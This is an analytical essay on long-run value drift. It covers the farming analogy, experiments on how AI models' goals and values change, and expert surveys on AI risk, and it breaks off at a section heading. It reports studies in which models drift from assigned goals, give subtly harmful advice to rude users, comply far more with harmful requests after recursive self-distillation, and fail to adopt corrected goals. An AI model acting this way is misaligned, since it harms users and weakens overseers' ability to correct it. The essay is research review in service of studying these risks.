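Assadi's proposed link between farming and the future is that a way of life can spread because it lets groups grow and take territory, whether or not anyone would choose it. The evidence on farming supports this quite well. Farming probably took more work per calorie than foraging, but it supported denser populations, and in Europe it spread mainly through farmers having more descendants. Digital minds that copied themselves whenever it was profitable would spread for much the same reason.

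Societies can resist competitive pressure for a long time. The Pitted Ware people lived mainly without farming for a thousand years in a region that farmers had already reached. Britain spent large sums for decades to suppress the profitable slave trade. Many rich countries have birth rates too low to replace their populations. However, none of these examples comes near the length of time that matters for the whole future.

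The choice of example also matters. Farming is a famous example partly because Diamond and others argue that it went so badly. It would be fairer to list the major changes that competition helped to spread, without first looking at how they turned out, and then count the bad ones. Industrialisation would be on that list, because countries that industrialised could easily defeat countries that didn't. It brought terrible conditions for many early workers but made their descendants much richer and healthier.

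We could learn almost nothing about the rate of bad outcomes from one bad case and one good case. Someone who started out thinking every possible rate equally likely would now be 90% confident that the true rate is between 14% and 86%. More cases would narrow the range, but history may not contain many changes as large as farming. People invented farming independently in several regions, which could add to the number of cases, but regions that merely received it from a neighbour shouldn't count separately.

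Assadi points out that Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across continents, so they couldn't have stopped farming even if they had all wanted to. Modern states can at least negotiate. AI systems that need not age or die might also preserve a choice once someone had made it. But these advantages help only if people use them in time, and digital minds could multiply in days, whereas farming took thousands of years to cross Europe.

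Future harm could also last longer than the harm to early farmers, which may have been partly temporary. In Marciniak and colleagues' main analysis, people's height relative to their genetic predictions rose in each period after the Neolithic, and by the Iron Age the gain was 3.27 cm. Adjusting for ancestry removes most of the difference between Neolithic and later people, so this recovery is uncertain. Stock and colleagues find that people in central and northern Europe grew taller at about the time they evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. New foods and inventions kept changing how farming affected health. If technology one day stops advancing, as Assadi thinks it might, a harmful way of life could continue without any such change.

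The comparison is therefore good evidence that competition can spread a way of life nobody planned across most of the world. But it can't provide a probability that this will happen again or the numbers for Assadi's lower bound. He seems to agree. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he calls the farming story a plausible big-picture account that makes the concern worth thinking about, and notes that early farmers left no memoirs explaining what they wanted. He also acknowledges that the example may be wrong and farming may have been better.

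### From measured change to loss

Of the four claims, the claim that values change has the strongest evidence. Surveys show that the values of whole countries can shift within a few decades and can reverse direction. Farming and abolition both bear on control. Foragers lost control to farmers who outnumbered them, while abolitionists gained enough influence to make a powerful state act against its economic interests. The evidence on persistence covers centuries for some attitudes and millennia for farming, both tiny fractions of a million years.

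The evidence from history and surveys does not measure loss, because whether a change is a loss depends on the standard used to judge it. Farming may well have been a loss for the health of the average person in 5000 BC, but it was an enormous gain in the number of people who got to live. Someone who also counts modern medicine and everything else that farming made possible might call it one of the best things that ever happened, even if nobody at the time could have foreseen those benefits.

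Asking the people who live with a change doesn't solve the problem either. Assadi expects that future agents will probably find their world reasonable, however it came about. Similarly, a farmer who had known only farming might have pitied the foragers.

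## Experiments on how the values of AI systems change

In the futures that Assadi and Carlsmith describe, AI systems that never age and that their owners can copy do most of the work. Both drift and lock-in then depend on how well these systems keep their goals. History has no examples of how values change in such systems, but researchers can now test a small part of this on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

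AI models may not have values in the way people do. Experimenters measure how a model answers moral or political questions, what it chooses in a task or, less often, the patterns of activity inside it. Any of these can change without the others changing.

### Keeping an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal in its standing instructions, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received news articles and emails that argued for the opposite goal but did not order it to change. The drift score was how much smaller a share of the budget the model put into stocks suited to its assigned goal than in a run without this pressure.

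Given a simple instruction to pursue profit, four models released in 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. When the goal was to cut emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any of the newer models they tested. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the trading tests. In another version, models had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the main one. Many put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, so their portfolios still partly reflected the temporary goal.

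Drift therefore spread from one model to another, but neither model changed permanently. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds, stayed the same, so a fresh run would start without any drift. The evidence is also fairly limited, since the first takeover test used a single record of GPT-4o-mini's drift, and none of the models is newer than 2025.

In a second setting, Menon and colleagues told models running a hospital queue to put insured patients first, then pressed them to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models stuck to their instructions, though by most people's standards a model that "drifted" here would have behaved better. The tests measure how consistently a model pursues an assigned goal, and that consistency helps lock in the goal whether it is good or bad.

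### How training sets a model's opinions

Training can change a model more permanently. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then usually *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Many then use *preference optimisation*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better.

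To see when opinions form, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, repeatedly asked models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 550 questions on 11 topics during training. Another model classed each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Fine-tuning had a large effect, often very early. When one Llama model was fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was fine-tuned on artificial examples instead, it became more supportive of immigration.

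Neither the conversations nor the artificial examples were meant to teach political opinions. But the conversations were mostly neutral and the artificial examples mostly supportive, and the models learned these stances while being trained to follow instructions.

These opinions then largely survived preference optimisation, apparently because the better and worse answers in standard datasets usually express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common training method changed opinions a lot. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier version, changed support for immigration by 0.02 or less. Developers could therefore have changed the opinions by choosing different data and a different method.

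This looks a little like the finding that people settle into their values early, except that a developer can set the size of the penalty, while people can't choose how strongly their next experience will affect them.

### Traits that training did not aim at

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether models pick up traits from fictional humans. One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which a helpful character gives advice. In 100 of them, the character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, but never with polite ones. For a model trained only on the harmless stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

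Preferences also transferred, even when no character stated them. In some stories, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. A model trained on neutral stories chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 43% of the time. The rate was 16% after training on stories about helpers who disliked spreadsheets and 66% after training on stories about helpers who liked them. The preference also spread to tasks that weren't in the stories, such as logic puzzles.

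The experiment most relevant to long-run values concerned whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. In the stories, half the advocates had links to elite universities and half to less prestigious ones. The model gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time when the characters with elite links favoured future generations, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

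The random group's stories presented both positions, and its answers to open questions hardly differed from those of the original model. But when asked to choose between two charities, it chose the future-focused one 69.2% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the original. Anyone who used only one of these measures could therefore have reported either dramatic drift or stability, depending on which they used.

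Some traits may pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In *subliminal learning*, a model told to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. If so, the result may have little bearing on how traits would spread under other training methods.

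### Whether these changes can be undone

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models they trained to write insecure computer code also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, a more alarming side effect that they called *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model types, sizes and methods, although researchers don't agree on why it happens. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it much more fragile, because small details of the training data can make it appear or disappear.

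Further training can often reverse the damage. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a second round of fine-tuning on good examples left misbehaviour low in most cases, even when those examples had little to do with the ones that caused it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first seemed to realign models almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. With length controlled, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models, which suggests that a repaired model is not necessarily more resistant to later harmful training.

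In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. The researchers then shifted its internal activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty before the training. This raised its score on an honesty test above the original level, but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to between 21% and 24%. Some of the model's original structure had evidently survived the training, despite the large change in its behaviour.

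### Drift over repeated rounds

A single round of fine-tuning resembles one generation of cultural change, but the long-run worry concerns many generations, each training the next. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) come closer to testing that in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*.

In *self-distillation*, a model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request and an extra cue, and the student is trained to respond the same way without it. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The researchers used harmless cues, such as a word of praise, and 20 harmful requests that the starting model handled safely.

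Over many rounds, the models became much more willing to help with harmful requests, including ones they hadn't trained on. On a test of 440 such requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in one model and from 26% to 94% in another. When the cue was an instruction not to help, compliance did not increase in this way. Even feedback from a simulated user who praised the model for refusing raised compliance from 31% to as much as 64%.

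In the original models, the harmless cues had left compliance unchanged or reduced it, so a developer who tested the cues only before training would have seen nothing wrong. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports that safety declines cumulatively as models train themselves.

But this may be better evidence that safety training is shallow than that values drift in general. Most of the change was in the first few words of the models' answers, where a refusal usually begins. The large figures also come from the most misaligned usable version of each model, because the researchers stopped at the round with the highest scores. After enough rounds, the models produced nonsense. Specially selected harmless requests caused the misalignment, but randomly chosen ones did not. Larger models changed more, but the largest had only 32 billion weights, so it's unclear whether the result applies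 to the most advanced systems.

### Feedback between models and their users

Models also learn from people whose opinions they influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could trap a population in a false belief. Each person tells an AI adviser what she thinks, and the adviser combines everyone's views and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the adviser learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

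In their model, a group of *N* members consists of one AI and *N* − 1 people. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means treating that belief as just as reliable as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if:

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 exceed the threshold. Below it, people's own observations eventually lead them to the truth. The result assumes that people never realise they are counting the same evidence twice, so it shows how things could go wrong but doesn't predict that they will.

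The researchers also used a language model to simulate 100 people. On each of four political and social topics, the simulated people ended up close to one extreme or the other after consulting a shared adviser. But the researchers had told them to trust the adviser and gave them no new evidence from elsewhere.

Data on real users are more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after all three of the model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

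This is weak evidence that feedback narrows what people write about, and weaker evidence that it changes what they believe. People might use an updated chatbot for different tasks without changing any of their opinions. A year of data also can't show whether the change is permanent.

### From one training run to civilisation

These experiments make parts of the case for drift more plausible. Training can change values that nobody meant to change, and these changes can spread to other tasks and models and build up over repeated rounds. But the conclusion that drift would lead to a large long-run loss also depends on many assumptions about selection, correction and control that the data don't cover.

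Developers discard some of the models they train and release the ones that perform well and attract customers. This selection could remove harmful traits or favour models that flatter people. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) finds that self-serving strategies can spread through a group of AI agents when individuals profit from them and others imitate them. The result demonstrates selection only in a small artificial setting, so it does not establish which traits would prevail among real companies with customers, regulators and reputations.

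People also correct models that go wrong, and the long-run result depends heavily on how often they succeed. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5% chance of acquiring some harmful value if the previous one lacked it. Without correction, the value has a 92% chance of appearing within 50 generations. If each affected generation has a 50% chance of being corrected, the value will be present about 9% of the time in the long run, compared with about 83% if the chance of correction is 1%. None of these experiments measures the chance of correction for real developers, let alone for a future society that may have come to share the value.

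*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. Even if this is true, it applies only to isolated societies. Correction from outside might preserve safety, as long as the people or systems doing the correcting don't drift in the same direction.

Tests of chatbots also can't show whether AI systems will ever decide how most resources are used, because that depends on law, ownership and power. The agents in the investment experiments managed imaginary money, and the models that gave opinions about immigration had no control over any border.

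The experiments also cover very little time. If a new generation of models appeared every year, even a hundred generations would cover only a century.

### Why copying could make values more stable

The opposite inference builds on Assadi's point that owners could restore an earlier copy of a system whose goals had drifted. Developers can already do this by saving a model's weights. Newer models also keep their assigned goals better than older ones, which suggests that goal retention may improve as AI advances.

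But identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. The models in Menon and colleagues' takeover test drifted without any change to their weights, because their context included another model's record. A perfectly preserved model could also behave differently when it encounters new events and ideas.

Restoring old weights also fails to stop drift if the training data have changed. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight language models on one another's writing for five generations, starting from the original weights each time. The models still drifted together towards a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", because each generation learned from text written by the previous one. This was a change in style rather than values, but values could spread through text in the same way.

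Owners could avoid this by never retraining the restored model, but it would gradually become out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) finds that weights restored in every generation preserve old knowledge perfectly but contain nothing about how the world has since changed. *Story Imprinting* suggests that teaching such a model new things could also change its preferences, because today's models don't store their values separately from the weights that training changes.

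An owner may therefore have to choose between freezing a system, which would then fall behind, and letting it keep learning, which might change its values. Freezing would be less of a disadvantage if technology stopped improving, but the values might already have drifted by then.

Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that resists drift could also be harder to correct if its goal is wrong. When they rewrote the instructions halfway through a simulation, two of the models consistently failed to adopt the new goal. For someone worried about harmful lock-in, such a failure is at least as troubling as drift.

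### A more direct experiment

A better test would follow values through many generations of models that train one another. Researchers could start with several models whose values differ, let each generation write the examples and feedback that train the next, and continue for at least 20 generations. They could run four versions:

| Version | What happens between generations | What it would test |
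|---|---|---|
| No correction | Models supply all the training data | Whether changes grow, cancel out or level off |
| Human text | People's writing makes up a quarter of the data | Whether outside material restores values or only slows drift |
| Active correction | A team with a limited budget looks for changes and tries to reverse them | How often people notice and fix harmful shifts |
| Selection | Only the most profitable models in a simulated market train the next generation | Whether competition favours particular values |

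Liu and Han's study is a template for the first two. In their experiment, human text made the models change more slowly, but along the same path. Whether values also behave this way matters, because a correction that only slows drift would make little difference over a very long period.

Researchers should compare each generation with the first, as *SAHOO* (2026) does, and not just with the one before it. If support for some moral position moves two percentage points each generation, every step will look trivial. After 20 generations, the total change would be 40 points if every step went in the same direction, but typically only about nine if each step were equally likely to go up or down. The size of the total change would therefore help to show whether something is pushing values in one direction or they are changing at random.

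Researchers would need several identical runs of each version to tell drift from ordinary variation in training. They should measure answers, choices and internal states together, since *Story Imprinting* shows how much two measures of the same value can differ. They should also check that the models remain capable, because if a model has started to write nonsense, the loss of its values is just part of a general breakdown.

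The timing of correction also needs testing. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of models that lose items of knowledge over generations. Once a population uses its own output, which lacks those items, as its reference, real data no longer restore them. To test whether this happens with values, researchers could begin correcting some groups of models after three generations and others after fifteen. Some correctors could use the original models as their reference, and others only the latest generation, as a society that had forgotten its earlier values would have to.

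## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about the long-run future, but nearly all of them are about extinction, large disasters or the arrival of advanced AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about value drift.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting events a few months or years ahead. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, they read another team's arguments and gave their last forecasts. They could earn money by persuading others.

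The overall figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and those for AI from 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*:

| Risk by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

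The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a later project, worried and sceptical forecasters debated AI at greater length, but their views also converged little.

Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. This suggests that their answers depended partly on a general sense of how fragile the world is, which would probably affect their answers about value drift as well. The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every cause. But this is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone can know what her colleagues think and still share their mistakes.

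Some of the tournament's questions concerned the next few years, and the institute has since scored them. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), it found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given about a 2% chance and experts about 9%.

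The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and the long-run risks they gave, so the experts' greater short-run accuracy does not establish that they are also closer to the truth about extinction. A participant could misjudge how soon AI will solve hard maths problems and still be right about whether it will cause human extinction.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. One question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters had underestimated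 AI progress more than experts in 2022, but they now expected this milestone sooner than experts did.

When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours. The evaluation group METR added a new model to its results on May 8, which changed the starting point while people were still answering. Those who answered in April may therefore have relied on different facts from those who answered in mid-May.

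The panel was more cautious about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates matter for drift mainly because advanced AI could create the digital minds and the means of lock-in that earlier arguments assume. An earlier date leaves less time for values to change before lock-in becomes possible, but it is not evidence about which values will prevail at that point. Someone who moves her forecast from 2050 to 2035 therefore has no obvious reason to change her estimate of how much a drifted future would be worth.

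### Whether advanced AI will be good or bad

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. One of its questions is much more directly about value. Respondents are asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five outcomes to show how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run".

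*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the 2016 survey, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results from 2,704 people in 2023:

| Long-run impact on humanity | 2016 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
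| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer to a separate item. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68.3% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

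Any expected value for the future calculated from these answers depends almost entirely on the value assigned to each category. Someone with an easygoing view might assign the five outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on the 0-to-1 scale, in which case the mean answers give an expected value of 0.55. Someone with a fussy view might assign them 0.1, 0.01, 0.005, 0.001 and 0, in which case the same answers give 0.03.

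The main problem is that the top category is too broad. A common-sense utopia confined to one solar system would surely count as "rapid growth in human flourishing", so a researcher who expects that would give the same answer as one who expects something near-perfect. The question also covers every effect of advanced AI, whether or not anyone's values change, and it is about the impact on humanity, which might leave out most of the minds that exist by then.

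A much smaller survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), used wording closer to an estimate of loss. Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 replies were spread over most of the scale, with a median of around 30%.

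That question is a good template because it names a cause and measures the outcome in value. But it doesn't quantify "drastically", and "could have been" might mean either the best feasible future or the future without this failure. The respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, many because they already thought it was high. A version that defined those two terms and replaced misbehaving AI with "value drift" would be almost exactly the right question, but no large survey appears to have asked it.

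### Extinction, disempowerment and the 2024 survey

AI Impacts collected responses to its most recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results by Portfolio. About 10% replied. They gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median had been 5% a year earlier.

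This question is closer to drift than a question about extinction alone because it includes disempowerment. If people permanently lose power to systems with other values, then the control claim is true, and the persistence claim probably is too. But the question combines disempowerment with extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% belongs to each. It also assumes that disempowerment is about as bad as extinction, which Hanson and others dispute.

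The 2023 answers weakly suggest that some researchers dispute it too. The mean chance of extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, but the mean chance of an "extremely bad" long-run impact was only 9%. If respondents expected machines of this kind to arrive and all regarded permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. Perhaps some think that humans could lose power without most value being lost. The question format could also explain the gap, since people often give an outcome a higher probability when they consider it alone than when they divide 100% among several.

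The 2024 survey also covered researchers' concerns about the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 77% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in the large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70% in authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, compared with only 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Manipulation could change a society's values, and a dictator with AI could lock them in. The answers show that many researchers take these mechanisms seriously, but not how long they expect the effects to last.

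### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asks for the year by which high-level machine intelligence will have a 50% chance of existing. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when the 2024 survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the answer was 2098, which is 56 years later. The two dates should be fairly close, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. This inconsistency makes it hard to have much faith in researchers' answer to a single question about something as vague as the future's value.

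Definitions of catastrophe vary at least as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is about 0.025% of global wealth, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the Persuasion Tournament's. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards, including the centralisation of power, which is at least relevant to lock-in.

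Readers can also mistake what a figure refers to. For the institute's 2026 panel, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could be certain of that prediction while believing those panellists would be wrong. The institute corrected the wording after criticism.

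Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking about extinction encourages the idea that AI threatens it. Another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, gives this objection some support, since only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. But a person can think that a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. An open question would probably be even less useful for measuring concern about value drift, because people rarely volunteer a concern they have no name for.

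### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. People who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The event's survey used slightly different wording, but the estimates probably differ mainly because people who go to such events are already worried.

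Low response rates leave room for a similar bias in the big surveys. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. Among everyone invited, the share could range from about 4%, if all those who didn't answer would have given a lower probability, to about 96%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts found that most groups had responded at similar rates in 2023. But it can compare only traits it can observe, such as career stage, and it can't observe how worried nonrespondents are about AI.

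*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a survey of AI researchers might be biased even if everyone responded, because people who choose to research AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can do. For value drift, it isn't clear which experts to survey. Historians may know how values changed in the past, economists how competition works, and philosophers which futures are worth having, but none of them has been able to check a thousand-year forecast against what happened.

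Asking AI systems doesn't solve this problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the corresponding range for human researchers was 0% to 70%. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to be making independent judgements and may largely be averaging what people have written.

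### Very small probabilities

People are bad at distinguishing probabilities such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, and the format of a question can change their answers by several orders of magnitude. The Persuasion Tournament's organisers tested this on members of the public. When people answered in percentages, they typically gave extinction risks of a few per cent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the typical answer was below one in ten million.

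The mean is especially sensitive to this. If 95 people think a risk is 0.1% and five others write 50% to mean "no idea", the mean is 2.6%, even though almost nobody thinks the risk is that high. The median stays at 0.1%, but it will also be too high if most people round up.

Forecasters won't be able to correct such errors quickly by checking outcomes. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and survival to 2100 would be hardly any evidence for the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 6%. The two estimates imply survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.94, a ratio of about 1.05.

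This problem takes a different form for value drift, because people who expect large losses mostly don't think they are unlikely. On a fussy view, the small probability is the chance of a future *close to the best feasible one*. Someone who thinks this chance is 0.1% but writes 5%, because 5% feels like a small number, makes the future look much better than she thinks it is. People usually worry that extinction surveys exaggerate danger, but the same habit could make a survey about value too optimistic.

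### Forecasts over decades

Few people have recorded precise forecasts that were then checked decades later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance as their forecasts approached about five years ahead.

Some subjects are more predictable than others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise didn't help even in the short run. Population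 is even easier to predict. In 1958, the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

Like population, values may be easier to forecast than borders, because many of the adults of 2045 are already adults. If people settle into their values early, a survey of today's twenty-year-olds is evidence about the society they will run. But trends in values can reverse quickly, as the trend in religious belief did after 2007. A reasonable guess is that forecasts of values are useful for a decade or two and then get worse, though nobody has the data to say how fast.

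Skill at short-run forecasting may also be only partly relevant to long-run questions. Most things don't change much in a year, so a good short-run forecaster learns to bet on the status quo. If an institution has a 1% chance of ending each year, the prediction that it will still exist is right 99% of the time over one year, 37% of the time over a century and less than 1% of the time over five centuries. A forecaster who is excellent at one-year questions may never have had to think about the longer periods.

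Forecasters improve partly by finding out when they were wrong, which can't happen with a question about the year 5000. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on the tournament's questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the same people do well on all three, that would be good evidence that forecasting skill lasts for decades. But that evidence would still be about events such as technical breakthroughs and wars, where everybody can agree afterwards on what happened.

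### Two questions that time could settle

"Value drift will cost most of the future's value" can't be scored as it stands. One can, however, write narrower questions about the claims on which it depends and settle them within ten years. Here is one about change:

> Will national averages on a fixed list of 50 World Values Survey questions change faster per year between the 2017–22 wave and the last wave completed before July 2036 than they did between the 2005–09 and 2017–22 waves?

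This question tests Hanson's prediction that values will change faster as everything else speeds up. With 1,000 respondents per country, chance alone would make an answer given by about half of them appear to move by almost two percentage points between waves. The shorter the interval between waves, the more this error inflates the annual rate of change, so the question should specify a correction in advance.

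The question leaves out the values of AI systems and doesn't distinguish steady change in one direction from movement back and forth. It also treats all change alike, so the answer would be "yes" whether values changed faster because more people came to care about animals or because more people came to admire dictators.

A second question concerns control:

> Before 1 January 2037, will any G20 country's law let an AI system own property in its own name, with no person or human-run organisation entitled to take it?

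A "yes" would mean that something other than a human could legally direct resources according to its own values. But humans could lose control in practice even if the answer is "no". Company directors could spend decades approving whatever their AI systems recommend while humans remain the legal owners, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A "yes" might also be good if the systems have decent values and deserve the rights.

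To learn anything from either question, people have to say beforehand how the answer would change their minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that drift will lead to the loss of most of the future's value. She puts the probability of a "yes" on AI property at 30% if that loss will happen and 20% if it won't. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" in ten years would raise her 40% to 50%, and a "no" would lower it to about 37%. Someone who thinks the property question has nothing to do with drift wouldn't change their estimate at all.

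Neither question is about loss. Researchers could try to cover it with the panel's method, by asking people today to predict what share of a panel in 2036 will say that the world's values have become worse. That question would have a definite answer, but the answer could miss a loss, because panellists whose values had drifted along with everyone else's would probably approve of the change.

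## Why experts disagree and what structured debates have found

In the Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months arguing about AI and hardly changed each other's minds. Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worry or that the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project to test these explanations. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

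Nobody appears to have run a structured debate on value drift. The closest substitute is the debate about AI risk, but only some of its results apply to value drift.

### Two months of argument

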